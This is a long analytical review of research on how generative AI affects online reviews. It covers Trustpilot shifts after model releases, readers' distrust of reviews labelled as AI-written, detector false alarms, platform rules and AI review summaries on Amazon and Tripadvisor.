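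Comparing reviews by Italian and foreign guests at the same hotels in Italy would be more convincing. Both groups have the same breakfast and street noise, but most of the foreigners could use ChatGPT once they got home. If only the Italians' reviews got shorter in April and returned to their earlier length in May, it would be hard to explain the change by anything other than the ban.

The finding about negative reviews is also a bit odd. Science Says illustrates it with a guest who doesn't like the room and one who writes "I hate the room!!", but chatbots tend to make text more polite. In Perera and colleagues' restaurant example, GPT-4 made a speaker's praise cooler. Perhaps furious guests were the most likely to ask ChatGPT for help. Longer complaints may also contain more negative words and so score as more negative, depending on how the researchers measured tone. Shan and Jia, in *Generative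 AI or Real Users?*, also found that Yelp reviews attributed to AI were more subjective, but those reviews were shorter and more positive. They compared reviews by different people, though, so their result could reflect differences between people who use AI and people who don't.

### Model releases and Trustpilot reviews

*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) examines manipulation on Trustpilot, a site for reviews of businesses. The study uses 13,818,281 reviews from 2023 and 2024. About 60 per cent of them were verified, meaning Trustpilot had linked them to a confirmed transaction or experience. Unverified reviews are easier to fake, so they should change more than verified ones if better or cheaper AI leads to more fakes.

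The researchers identified ten dates on which OpenAI cut a model's price for software developers, released a new model, or did both. They compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after, leaving out the date itself. The resulting sample had about 2.8 million reviews of 72,298 companies. The table shows how unverified reviews changed relative to verified ones, with changes in shares given in percentage points. Brackets mark estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

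| Dates | Average rating (stars) | One-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | −0.017 | +0.34 | −0.46 |
| Four with price cuts only | (−0.005) | (−0.02) | (−0.16) |
| Two with both | (−0.011) | (+0.20) | (−0.34) |
| Four with new models only | −0.032 | +0.70 | −0.86 |

Unsurprisingly, price cuts had no visible effect. OpenAI charges by the token, or word fragment, and the average review has 33 words, or roughly 45 tokens. At the March 2023 price of $0.002 per thousand tokens, the output for 10,000 reviews cost about 90 cents. Anyone who fakes reviews on that scale has bigger expenses, such as getting accounts that look real.

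Lerman and colleagues conclude that capability matters more than price. The results for the four releases don't fit this very well:

| New model in 2024 | Average rating (stars) | One-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May | −0.039 | +0.99 | −1.13 |
| GPT-4o mini, 18 July | −0.012 | −0.04 | −0.90 |
| o1-mini, 12 September | −0.036 | +1.03 | −0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini realtime, 18 December | −0.036 | +1.11 | −0.61 |

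GPT-4o mini was good at ordinary writing and cost a small fraction of GPT-4o's price, so it was probably the most useful of the four for mass-producing reviews. Yet the one-star share barely moved on average after its release. OpenAI built o1-mini mainly for mathematics and code, and the December model for live conversation, but the estimates for both are about as large as for GPT-4o. (The December estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.)

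Other events may explain some of these numbers. In the week after 18 December, people complain about Christmas parcels that haven't arrived. On 19 July, the day after GPT-4o mini's release, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted banks around the world. Comparison with verified reviews removes the effect of such events only if verified and unverified reviewers react equally, which seems doubtful. Unverified ratings of the same company were already about one star lower, perhaps because businesses encourage satisfied customers to leave verified reviews, while angry customers go to the site on their own.

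The large number of reviews also makes the results look more certain than they are. A week of delivery problems affects thousands of reviews at once, so the ten dates are closer to ten observations than to millions. If we treat each date as one observation, the one-star share rises by 0.29 points on average, with a margin of error of about 0.39. The average rating falls by 0.014 stars, only just more than its margin of error of 0.013. Repeating the analysis on hundreds of random dates would show how often differences this large occur. The paper's robustness checks instead cover single dates and company size.

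### Attacks on competitors or missing praise?

Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses use AI to attack their competitors. The source of a fake complaint is harder to identify than the source of fake praise, because any of the company's rivals could have written it. Convincing complaints also need believable detail, which better models can supply. This explanation is plausible, but the ratings could have shifted in the same direction without any additional complaints.

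Trustpilot removes about 6 per cent of reviews as fake, and the data contain only the reviews that remained. Suppose a new model leads to a surge of fake positive reviews, and Trustpilot's software removes them along with some older fakes and a few honest five-star reviews that look similar. The remaining reviews would then be more negative than before, even though all the new fakes were positive.

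The relative size of the two changes is one way to compare these explanations. Before the ten dates, an average of 26.4 per cent of a company's reviews on a given day had one star and 62.8 per cent had five. The table starts with 1,000 reviews in those proportions.

| Change to 1,000 reviews | One-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 one-star reviews | +0.37 | −0.31 |
| Remove 13 five-star reviews | +0.35 | −0.49 |
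| Measured on Trustpilot | +0.34 | −0.46 |

A drop in praise fits the measured figures better than a rise in complaints does. The comparison isn't decisive, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.1 points, and a mixture of the two would fit as well.

Two other results support the same conclusion. More one-star reviews from competitors should have raised the total number of one-star reviews, but Lerman and colleagues found no reliable increase. (The numbers of verified and unverified reviews were already diverging before access to ChatGPT changed, which makes them hard to interpret.) The researchers also divided companies into four groups by total number of reviews. The five-star share fell by 1.2 points in the group with the fewest reviews and 0.8 points in the group with the most, while the one-star share didn't change significantly in any group.

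The researchers think the filtering explanation is less likely. They argue that Trustpilot would probably react more slowly than people posting fake reviews, and that a general change in filtering wouldn't affect mainly the companies with the fewest and the most reviews. They see these companies as the most attractive targets, because a few bad reviews hurt a little-known business and a big one has many customers to lose. However, an unchanged filter may have removed more reviews because there was more fake praise, which could also be concentrated among certain companies. Data on the reviews Trustpilot removed, including dates and star ratings, would do much to settle this.

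### Bursts of reviews

Faked reviews may arrive in batches, so Lerman and colleagues also counted the days on which a company got at least 20 verified or at least 20 unverified reviews. After the four model releases, the chance of a company getting 20 to 99 unverified reviews in a day rose by 0.011 percentage points relative to verified ones, from a base of about 0.1 per cent. That is roughly 200 extra such days among some 64,000 companies over the four weeks that followed the releases. Across all ten dates, the bursts peaked around the third day.

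This rise in bursts is the most direct sign of coordinated activity in the study, but most of it followed the December release, just before Christmas. The change was close to zero or negative after the July and September releases. The bursts also don't show who was being targeted. The researchers counted one-star and five-star reviews together as extreme ratings, so a burst could be an attack or a company praising itself.

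### Did the texts become more alike?

Lerman and colleagues expected AI-written reviews to resemble each other. For each company, they averaged the embeddings of its reviews from the week before or the week after a given date, and measured how close each review was to that average. They did this separately for verified and unverified reviews, using only groups of at least ten reviews and randomly sampling a hundred from any group with more than that.

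For embeddings of equal length, this score is the square root of the mean pairwise similarity, counting each review's similarity of 1 with itself. Ten completely unrelated reviews would therefore score about 0.32, and a hundred would score 0.10. A company's reviews can seem more varied just because there are more of them, which makes the score awkward for studying bursts.

The average score was 0.604. After the ten dates, the score for unverified reviews changed by −0.0009 relative to verified ones (standard error 0.0006), so there was no sign of greater similarity. Length didn't change detectably either. These results are evidence against a broad change in how unverified reviews read, but they can't rule out a few formulaic fake reviews. If AI wrote one in 200 unverified reviews, and each was 0.05 closer to the average, the score would rise by only 0.00025, which is within the margin of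 error.

Honest reviewers who use ChatGPT could still be making reviews more alike. They are unlikely to change their habits within a week of a model release, and customers with verified purchases can paste in a chatbot's text as easily as anyone else. If verified and unverified reviews each became more uniform at the same rate, the difference in uniformity between the two groups would stay the same, and this method would not detect the change.

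## How readers judge reviews they think were written with AI

Yelp and Amazon don't tell readers whether a reviewer used ChatGPT, so readers have to guess from the writing. If AI-written reviews get fewer helpfulness votes, the texts may be worse, or readers may distrust anything that sounds like a chatbot. In 2023, Knight and Bart had only vote data and interpreted the lower counts as a sign of worse content. After running three experiments, Knight and colleagues instead attribute them to distrust, particularly the suspicion that the reviewer never visited the restaurant.

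### Votes on Yelp and Amazon

Knight and colleagues collected every Yelp review of 3,082 San Francisco restaurants from January 2022 to August 2023. From Amazon, they took up to ten reviews for each product in the camera, photo and video category. They ran the reviews through ZeroGPT, an online AI detector, and dropped those too short to score. This left 79,233 reviews from Yelp and 124,513 from Amazon.

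Reviews that ZeroGPT flagged after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 had about 0.9 fewer "useful" votes on Yelp, where the average review has 1.33, and about 4.6 fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon, where the average is 6.5. Both differences are roughly 70 per cent of the average, after allowing for length, star rating, tone and price. They equal only 16.6 per cent of a standard deviation on Yelp and 14.2 per cent on Amazon. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the vote counts spread, is large (5.51 votes on Yelp) because a few reviews collect a great many votes.

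The loss of votes seems too large to come from dislike of AI alone. Part of it is more likely due to the reviews' age, because the equation behind these estimates doesn't control for when a review appeared. It compares flagged reviews from after ChatGPT's release with unflagged reviews from the whole period, and older reviews have had longer to collect votes. The problem is worse on Amazon, where the data go back to the 1990s and many of the unflagged reviews are several years older than the flagged ones.

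Age could also explain why, among Amazon reviews written before ChatGPT existed, those that ZeroGPT flagged had more votes than unflagged ones, by 8.0 per cent of a standard deviation. Knight and colleagues think the flagged reviews were well written, and that readers valued polish until it began to look like ChatGPT's writing. When they control for writing style, both the early advantage and the later penalty shrink by about half, which fits their explanation. If they are right, people who have always written polished reviews now get fewer votes for them, even if they don't use AI.

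### The same reviewers before and after ChatGPT

To account for age and differences between reviewers, the researchers compared each reviewer's average votes before and after ChatGPT's release, allowing for changes that affected everyone. On Yelp, when the share of a reviewer's texts that ZeroGPT flagged rose by one standard deviation, their useful votes tended to fall by 6.5 per cent of a standard deviation. On Amazon, the estimated fall was 3.3 per cent of a standard deviation, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

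The 6.5 and 16.6 per cent figures are in different units. In the same units, the within-reviewer effect of 6.5 per cent would probably be the larger of the two. ZeroGPT flagged 2.1 per cent of the Yelp reviews, so for people who wrote one review in each period, a standard deviation in the flagged share would be √(0.021 × 0.979), or about 14 percentage points. Going from no flagged reviews to only flagged ones is a change about seven times that size, which would mean a loss of about 45 per cent of a standard deviation in votes.

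The finding also rests on few people. The researchers could match 4,841 Yelp reviewers across the two periods. They also compared the early votes of reviewers whom ZeroGPT later flagged with those of everyone else. The standard error of that comparison is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which implies that only around a hundred reviewers were flagged. Those reviewers had slightly more early votes than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If it was, it would have faded anyway, and the fading would appear in the results as an effect of AI.

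The researchers also cannot be sure that "the same reviewer" is one person. They identified Yelp users by first name, last initial and place, so several people called Michael L. in San Francisco would count as one.

### What detector errors do to the estimates

The AI detector ZeroGPT flagged about 1.5 per cent of Yelp reviews as AI-written in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and about 2.3 per cent in July 2023. If its rate of false alarms stayed the same, about two thirds of the Yelp reviews it flagged in 2023 were false alarms. On Amazon, where the flagged share rose from about 3 to 6 per cent, about half would be.

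Wrongly flagging reviews as AI-written usually makes the measured effect smaller than the real one. If only a third of the flagged reviews involved AI and the rest got normal votes, the real AI reviews must have lost three times as many votes as measured. On Yelp that would be 2.7 votes per review, twice as many as the average review gets. A review can't lose more votes than it would have received, so unless ChatGPT users' reviews would otherwise have been unusually popular, the original estimate must include something besides a penalty for AI.

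Knight and colleagues draw a different conclusion from a similar calculation. In one of their experiments, readers were only 6.8 percentage points more likely to think that AI wrote most of a review if ZeroGPT had flagged it. The researchers argue that this poor guessing reduces the penalty about fifteenfold (1 ÷ 0.068), so readers who could always recognise AI would mark it down by a full standard deviation, which on Yelp would be more than five votes.

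The 6.8 points seem to me better evidence for the opposite.

If readers hardly suspect flagged reviews more than others, suspicion can't reduce those reviews' votes by much. In the experiments, telling people that ChatGPT wrote a review lowered its usefulness rating by 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations, judging by the standard errors. Multiplying this by 6.8 per cent gives a penalty of 3 to 6 per cent of a standard deviation, compared with 16.6 per cent in the field. The comparison is rough because ratings and votes are different measures, but it leaves most of the lost votes unexplained.

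False alarms also weaken the evidence that people weren't using AI only to flood the sites with extreme ratings. The researchers infer this from the similar mixes of star ratings in flagged and unflagged reviews. But if people wrote most of the flagged Yelp reviews without AI, the two groups would look similar whatever the AI users were doing.

### Changing the label and the text separately

The experiments avoid most of these problems because the researchers decided who saw what. The researchers preregistered all three, which means they filed their plans before collecting data. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and rated reviews from 1 to 7 on qualities such as authenticity and usefulness.

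In the first study, 292 people each read two restaurant reviews. The researchers took 25 Yelp reviews that ZeroGPT hadn't flagged as AI-written and had ChatGPT rewrite each one "in your voice". They told participants that either "the customer herself" or ChatGPT had written the text, regardless of who actually had. The table shows differences in points from a customer's own text that was correctly labeled. Differences in brackets are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

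| Text | Label | Authentic | Helpful | Useful | Persuasive | Sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's rewrite | Customer | (−0.13) | (+0.27) | (+0.14) | (+0.26) | (−0.09) |
| ChatGPT's rewrite | ChatGPT | −1.77 | −0.55 | −0.64 | (−0.40) | −1.33 |
| Customer's own | ChatGPT | −2.53 | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1.06 | −2.16 |

When participants believed that a customer had written the review, they rated ChatGPT's version about as highly as the original. Labeling a review as ChatGPT's lowered the ratings of both versions, especially for authenticity and sincerity. This is good evidence that people can rate a review lower just because of who they think wrote it.

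The real author may still matter. Among reviews labeled as written by ChatGPT, the rewrites scored 0.9 points higher on usefulness than the customers' own texts. The researchers don't discuss this gap. Perhaps a line like "my husband had the ribs" seems like a lie when readers think ChatGPT wrote it, and the rewrites contained fewer such lines.

The rewrites were also based on real customers' accounts, so the experiment tested AI-assisted reviews. It can't show that readers would find reviews just as useful if ChatGPT had described a meal that never happened.

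### Reviews with no customer behind them

Shan and Jia gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that is weak by today's standards, only the name and address of a business and asked it for a comment. They generated 11,169 reviews this way for 104 shops and restaurants and compared them with the same number of real Yelp reviews. On average, the AI reviews were 47 words shorter, took almost four more years of schooling to read on the Gunning Fog index, and gave 0.56 more stars.

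The gap in stars was larger for businesses with lower overall ratings. The researchers estimated that GPT-3.5 gave about 1.3 stars more than customers did to a business rated 3 overall, but almost the same as customers to one rated 4.5. It seems to have praised nearly everything, so readers would have learned little from its reviews about which restaurants to avoid. A reader who saw only one positive review would have had no way of noticing this.

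Nobody rated Shan and Jia's texts, but in another experiment 302 people read one of three kinds of five-star restaurant review: reviews by customers, polished AI fabrications, or AI fabrications with human-like mistakes added. All three kinds made people keener to visit the restaurant, and there were no significant differences between them, including in how trustworthy, informative or fake they seemed. With about a hundred people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Still, the result fits the first experiment by Knight and colleagues, in which readers showed no preference for the customer's text unless a label gave them a reason to.

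### Distaste for AI, or suspicion of fakery?

Readers might judge an AI-written review less favorably because they dislike AI, or because they doubt that the reviewer really visited. Knight and colleagues tried to separate these motives in an experiment with 587 people. Customers wrote all the reviews, but each was labeled as written by the customer, by ChatGPT, or by the customer with editing by ChatGPT. Half the participants also read that the review was based on a "verified in-person experience". This assurance should remove the penalty for AI use if readers only suspect that the visit was made up, but the penalty should remain if they dislike AI itself.

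The main analysis left out participants who saw the assurance but still didn't believe that the reviewer had been there. The table shows the results with and without these participants. The comparison in each case is with a review that was attributed to the customer and carried no assurance. Brackets again mark differences indistinguishable from zero.

| Label and quality | No assurance | Verified, without doubters | Verified, everyone |
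|---|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT: authentic | −1.35 | (−0.30) | −0.78 |
| Written by ChatGPT: useful | −0.76 | (+0.09) | (−0.25) |
| Edited by ChatGPT: authentic | −0.71 | (−0.26) | −0.60 |
| Edited by ChatGPT: useful | −0.62 | (−0.13) | −0.42 |

When readers who suspected fakery are excluded, the penalty largely disappears, and the researchers conclude that this suspicion is the main cause. With all readers included, about half of the penalty for "written by ChatGPT" and nearly three quarters of the penalty for "edited by ChatGPT" remain, on average across the five qualities.

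The preregistered plan excluded sceptical people from the verified groups, removing 86 ratings (about 15 per cent of those groups' total), but kept equally sceptical people in the groups that saw no assurance. Sceptics presumably give low ratings, so this makes verification look more effective. The result for all participants is the relevant one for a platform considering a tag, because its sceptical users will see the tag too.

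The figures for editing also suggest that suspicion of fake reviews doesn't fully explain readers' lower ratings. A customer who wrote a review and had ChatGPT edit it presumably ate the meal, yet the "edited" label lowered perceived usefulness by about four fifths as much as the "written" label did. Verification helped edited reviews only a little, perhaps because readers already assumed the customer had eaten there. Some readers may dislike AI, and others may worry that the edit changed what the customer meant.

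Readers may also overestimate how much AI contributed to a review labeled "AI-generated". *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people assume AI did all the work. In that study's first experiment, the label lowered belief in news headlines whether they were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for labeling a headline as false. An honest reviewer might therefore lose less trust with a label that explained what the AI had done than with a bare "AI-generated".

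Readers' suspicion of AI-written reviews may be more reasonable on some sites than on others. ABC News reports that the Transparency Company, which detects fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It judged nearly 14 per cent of them likely fake and was highly confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million, or about 3 per cent. The figures don't show how many of the AI reviews were fake, but even if all of them were, they would make up less than a quarter of the fakes. AI use is weak evidence of fraud on a site like Tripadvisor, if Tripadvisor is right that real travellers write most of its AI reviews, but it could be strong evidence on a site where few honest customers use chatbots.

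### Guessing without labels

The third experiment by Knight and colleagues did not label the reviews, which makes it more like reading Yelp. Each of 286 people rated six reviews from a set of 50, half of which ZeroGPT had flagged as AI-written, and then estimated how much of each review AI had written. The flagged reviews scored slightly lower on authenticity (by 0.18 points) and sincerity (by 0.16 points). The differences in helpfulness, usefulness and persuasiveness were too small to distinguish from zero.

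Readers rated flagged reviews 0.89 points lower for authenticity and 0.31 points lower for usefulness when they thought AI had written at least half of the text. The researchers take this as support for the idea that believing AI wrote a review lowers its ratings. But participants rated each review before they guessed its author, so some may have guessed AI because they found the review bland. ZeroGPT also raises false alarms, so AI may have written only about eight of the 25 flagged reviews.

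Readers' suspicion may also depend on what else is on the site. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon book reviews, cites earlier work on a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written text less when they believe it is mixed with human text. Review sites contain both, so a growing number of AI reviews could make readers warier of human ones as well.

### When AI help makes a writer more convincing

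Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that AI help improves readers' impressions when readers aren't told about it. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals such as compulsory Covid-19 vaccination. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, their bullet points, or only a number from 0 to 100 for how much they agreed with the proposal. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

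Readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer on a scale from 0 to 100. They thought the writers were more confident, more optimistic and more extreme in their opinions, but less angry. They also thought the writers were better educated and richer.

The gain in informativeness may not carry over to reviews. General knowledge is enough for a model to produce a sound argument about vaccination, but not to describe a particular meal. If a diner gives it only "four stars, nice place", any detail it adds about the food is a guess. The distortions were smallest when the model rewrote a full paragraph, averaging 4.8 points across the 20 scales, and largest when it had only the number, averaging 10.5. For reviews, this suggests that using a model to rewrite a customer's own draft is safer than using it to write the draft.

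The study also gives the clearest evidence so far that AI help can make people seem more alike to readers. Ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs varied significantly less on 22 of 29 measures, partly because the models helped the weakest writers most. People whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained less than 3. Unconfident writers may welcome the change, but if hesitant and certain diners sound equally sure of themselves, it's harder for readers to know whose verdict on a restaurant to trust.

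Readers acted on these impressions. In a follow-up, 802 people decided how much of 20 pence to give a paragraph's writer, knowing whatever they gave would triple and the writer could choose how much to return. They gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more. The difference was 2.49 pence when AI had changed readers' impressions a lot and 0.58 pence when it had changed them little.

This seems to contradict the penalty Knight and colleagues found, but their participants knew, or thought they knew, that AI was involved. Together, the two studies suggest that AI help benefits writers who don't disclose it but hurts those who do. If a platform asked reviewers to disclose AI use, mostly the honest ones would then do so, and readers would penalise them for it. However, political paragraphs differ from restaurant reviews, and study participants may edit less carefully than usual when no real vote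 or dinner is at stake.

### Badges and proof of purchase

Knight and colleagues compared the same Yelp reviewers over time. Elite reviewers lost no votes when ZeroGPT flagged more of their texts, but for other reviewers, a one-standard-deviation rise in flagged texts was associated with a drop in votes of 17.2 per cent of a standard deviation. The researchers suggest that a badge assures readers that the review isn't fake, and they recommend reviewer badges as a remedy.

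The simpler comparison of individual reviews gives the opposite result, with a larger penalty for Elite reviewers (20.3 per cent of a standard deviation) than for the rest (9.1 per cent). The researchers attribute this to the weakest Elite reviewers and the strongest of the others taking up ChatGPT. The age of the reviews could also contribute, because Elite reviews tend to attract more votes and so gain more from extra months online.

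Yelp awards its Elite badge for the number and quality of someone's reviews, so the badge doesn't prove that they visited a particular restaurant. Elite reviewers may also have regular readers who vote for their reviews whatever they write. An experiment could test the badge's effect by showing the same review with and without it, but none of the three experiments did this.

A verified-purchase tag is closer to the assurance in the second experiment. *What Happens When Platforms Disclose the Purchase History Associated with Product Reviews?* (2026) proposes that such tags make reviews more credible but also raise concerns about acquisition bias, because people who chose to buy a product were probably inclined to like it. The tag also proves only the purchase, so someone who bought the camera can still post a chatbot's description of features they never tried.

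### What platforms and the law allow

The platforms differ in how they treat honest customers who use AI. Tripadvisor removes AI-written reviews even if they are honest, but its head of trust and safety described this as the policy "right now", according to NBC DFW, so it may change. Yelp requires a genuine first-hand experience and also bans third-party AI tools for writing reviews. Having ChatGPT fix the grammar of a truthful review appears to break that rule, although following Yelp's own checklist doesn't.

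Google's *Maps user-generated content policy* says that posts must be based on real experiences and information. Its *Prohibited & restricted content* page bans reviews that aren't, as well as reviews that businesses reward with money or discounts and reviews posted from several accounts to manipulate a rating. A truthful review with AI-polished wording appears to meet the requirement for real experience. Amazon and Trustpilot similarly told the Associated Press in late 2024 that customers could post AI-assisted reviews that reflected their genuine experience.

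A ban on AI wording harms honest people who don't use AI, because it depends on detectors that sometimes mistake human writing for AI. In 2025, Yelp received roughly 22 million reviews and filtered out a little over 2 per cent of them as suspected AI. ZeroGPT seems to have wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of Yelp reviews in 2022. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 330,000 of the 22 million reviews, though Yelp uses its own detection systems, which may well do better than ZeroGPT.

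The law in the United States and Britain mainly targets fabricated reviews. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 2024, forbids businesses to create or sell reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or what their experience was. It applies whether a person or an AI model wrote them. Because the rule targets businesses, it doesn't stop a customer from polishing an honest review with a chatbot.

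Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 defines a fake review as one that purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but doesn't. Since April 2025 it has banned businesses from submitting or commissioning such reviews. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fakes off their sites. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

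Rules requiring reviews to reflect genuine experience are harder to apply when a chatbot embellishes an account of a real visit. Suppose a diner types "great pasta, slow waiter" and gets back a paragraph saying that the sauce was rich and the waiter apologised. She did eat there, but those two details may be false, and a receipt wouldn't reveal that. She could delete them before posting, but writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues changed the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time.

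## AI summaries of reviews and the reviews written after them

On many sites, the first thing a customer reads about a hotel or product is now a language model's summary of its reviews. This summary can affect what people write, even though it isn't a writing aid. A guest who has just read that a hotel is clean, central and a little noisy may repeat those points in her review. She may instead write about the broken lift because the summary leaves it out, or decide that she has nothing to add and not write a review. Any review she writes becomes material for the next summary. Over time, reviews would become more alike if people repeated the summaries, and more varied if they wrote about what was missing.

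### From many reviews to one paragraph

Amazon introduced its AI summaries of reviews in August 2023. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) describes how they work. Software extracts the keywords that reviews mention most often and classifies each mention as positive or negative. A small language model then turns the results into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the keywords have no influence on the summary. If 20 of 100 reviewers call a blender easy to clean and the other 80 each mention something different, the summary will probably include "easy to clean", and it will omit the other 80 points.

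AI summaries give extra weight to reviews that resemble each other. These often include fakes, because people paid to praise a product tend to list its general merits. Zhai and Ching found that products more likely to have fake reviews got more positive summaries than their star ratings would suggest. The pattern disappeared among expensive products, for which fake reviews cost sellers more. Honest reviews that sound alike because the same chatbot polished them would presumably get extra weight too.

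Summaries can also be more positive than the reviews they summarize. *Soft Deception by Design*, which covers 905 Tripadvisor hotels and 96,630 reviews, found that the summaries scored 0.23 higher on average on its sentiment scale. The gap was about 0.2 for good hotels and up to 0.4 for bad ones, so the summaries made hotels look more similar than their reviews did. The British consumer organisation Which? reports in *The hidden dangers behind Tripadvisor's AI hotel summaries* that Tripadvisor's summary called a resort's cleanliness "spotless" while at least 412 holidaymakers who say they fell ill after staying there were taking legal action.

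### What readers take from a summary

*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which AI summaries of reviews increased purchase rates. The summaries also led people to read fewer detailed reviews and look at more hotels. The abstract gives no effect sizes. If the drop in reading is large, later reviewers will know the summary's points better than the details it left out, and fewer people will read their own reviews.

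Summaries also influence opinions. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants read the description first, then an AI summary and customer reviews, in either order. After each stage, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The summaries came from Amazon, but the researchers reversed the meaning of some, so that a "fast" autofocus became "slow".

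In the experiment, people's opinions moved towards the summary, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, which is the order Amazon's page encourages. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. But the participants hadn't used the products and didn't write reviews. Someone who has spent three nights in a hotel has much better evidence than a summary provides, so summaries probably affect reviewers' opinions less.

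### The same hotels on Tripadvisor and Expedia

Tripadvisor began showing AI summaries for selected hotels in November 2023. *The Effect of Review Summary*, a conference paper by Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025), covers 619 of these hotels in Texas, California and New York. It uses difference-in-differences to compare each hotel's reviews on Tripadvisor with its reviews on Expedia, which had no such summaries, from three months before the launch to three months after.

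The ranges in the table follow from the paper's standard errors.

| Change on Tripadvisor relative to Expedia | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | −18% | −22% to −14% |
| Average length | −3.9% | −7.8% to +0.1% |
| Average rating (stars) | +0.056 | +0.007 to +0.105 |
| Share of strongly negative reviews (points) | −1.2 | −2.2 to −0.2 |

The fall in the number of reviews is the clearest result, but 18 per cent seems too large. According to the launch announcement (*Tripadvisor Launches AI-Powered Hotel Review Summaries*, Hospitality Net), only some users in the United States and Canada saw the summaries at first, and Tripadvisor had not yet added them to its apps. If half of a hotel's potential reviewers could see its summary, 36 per cent of that half would have had to give up on writing a review for reviews to fall by 18 per cent. Many of them may have gone straight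 to the review form without looking at the summary.

The season may explain part of the decline. The data run from August to February, so the launch came just as summer travel ended. If holidaymakers favour Tripadvisor and business travellers favour Expedia, Tripadvisor's share of reviews would drop every winter. Repeating the comparison for the previous winter, when neither site had summaries, would test this.

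Another analysis in the paper appears to compare hotels that had summaries with similar hotels that didn't, which would largely avoid the seasonal problem. In that analysis, reviews fell by about 11 per cent among experienced reviewers and 9 per cent among inexperienced ones. A fall of around 10 per cent is easier to believe than 18 per cent, but it is still large given that many reviewers never saw the summaries.

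Cheng and colleagues say the missing reviews were mainly strongly negative, but their figures don't support this. Suppose 10 of a hotel's 100 reviews were strongly negative before the launch. Afterwards it would have 82 reviews, with about seven (8.8 per cent) strongly negative, so only about three of the 18 missing reviews would be strongly negative. The fall in the share of strongly negative reviews could still account for much of the rise in ratings. If those reviews had one star and the others averaged 4.2, the fall of 1.2 percentage points would raise the average by 0.038 stars, about two thirds of the measured change.

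### Imitation or a better match?

The conference paper reports that reviews came to resemble the summaries in topics, tone, length and readability. The researchers call this a learning effect and attribute it mainly to inexperienced reviewers. They measured similarity in topics by running a topic model on each review and summary and calculating the cosine similarity between their topic shares. This similarity rose by 0.007 after the launch, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 89,349 reviews, even a change that small is statistically significant, but no reader would notice it.

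The evidence that inexperienced reviewers were responsible is weaker still. Their topic similarity rose by 0.006, compared with 0.005 for experienced reviewers. Only the first increase is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is just 0.001, far smaller than its margin of error.

Reviews could also have become more similar to the summaries without reviewers imitating them. The summaries were overwhelmingly positive, so if some angry guests stopped posting, the remaining reviews would match the summaries better in tone. The share of reviews by experienced users fell by 3.9 percentage points, which could have changed the average length and topics of reviews. And if Tripadvisor had updated a summary before the researchers collected it, the summary would have been based partly on some of the later reviews.

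A second version of the study, *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality*, is listed as an HEC Paris research paper and dated February 2025. Cheng, Gao and colleagues again compare hotels on Tripadvisor and Expedia and find higher ratings, but they now report an "absence of consumer imitation". They argue instead that summaries helped guests choose hotels that suited them, so fewer had a bad stay. The abstract, which gives no figures, reports that ratings became less spread out and reviews more assertive, and that the effect was larger at hotels that guests were more uncertain about. It doesn't mention the fall in the number and length of reviews that the conference paper emphasised.

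The abstract doesn't explain why the imitation disappeared. An effect of 0.007 is small enough that a different sample or topic model could remove it, so the two versions differ more in their interpretation of the texts than in their findings about them.

Higher and less varied ratings could mean that summaries help guests choose hotels that suit them, or that just as many guests have bad stays but fewer of them complain. Timing could help distinguish these explanations. Many people who reviewed a hotel in late November 2023 had booked before the summary existed, so better matching should raise ratings gradually over the following months. If unhappy guests saw the summary and decided not to write, ratings should rise almost at once.

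### Why other studies found more reviews

Wang, Liang and Wei's study of Yelp's checklist cites two papers on the effects of summaries. Koo, Pu and Gao (2025), in *AI Review Summary, Customer Ratings, and Performance Entrenchment*, found that the text of later reviews became more similar to the summaries. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Sea of Reviews*, found that summaries increased the number of reviews. The citations do not give the size of these effects or the study designs, and they indicate a setting only for the second paper, whose subtitle places it in e-commerce.

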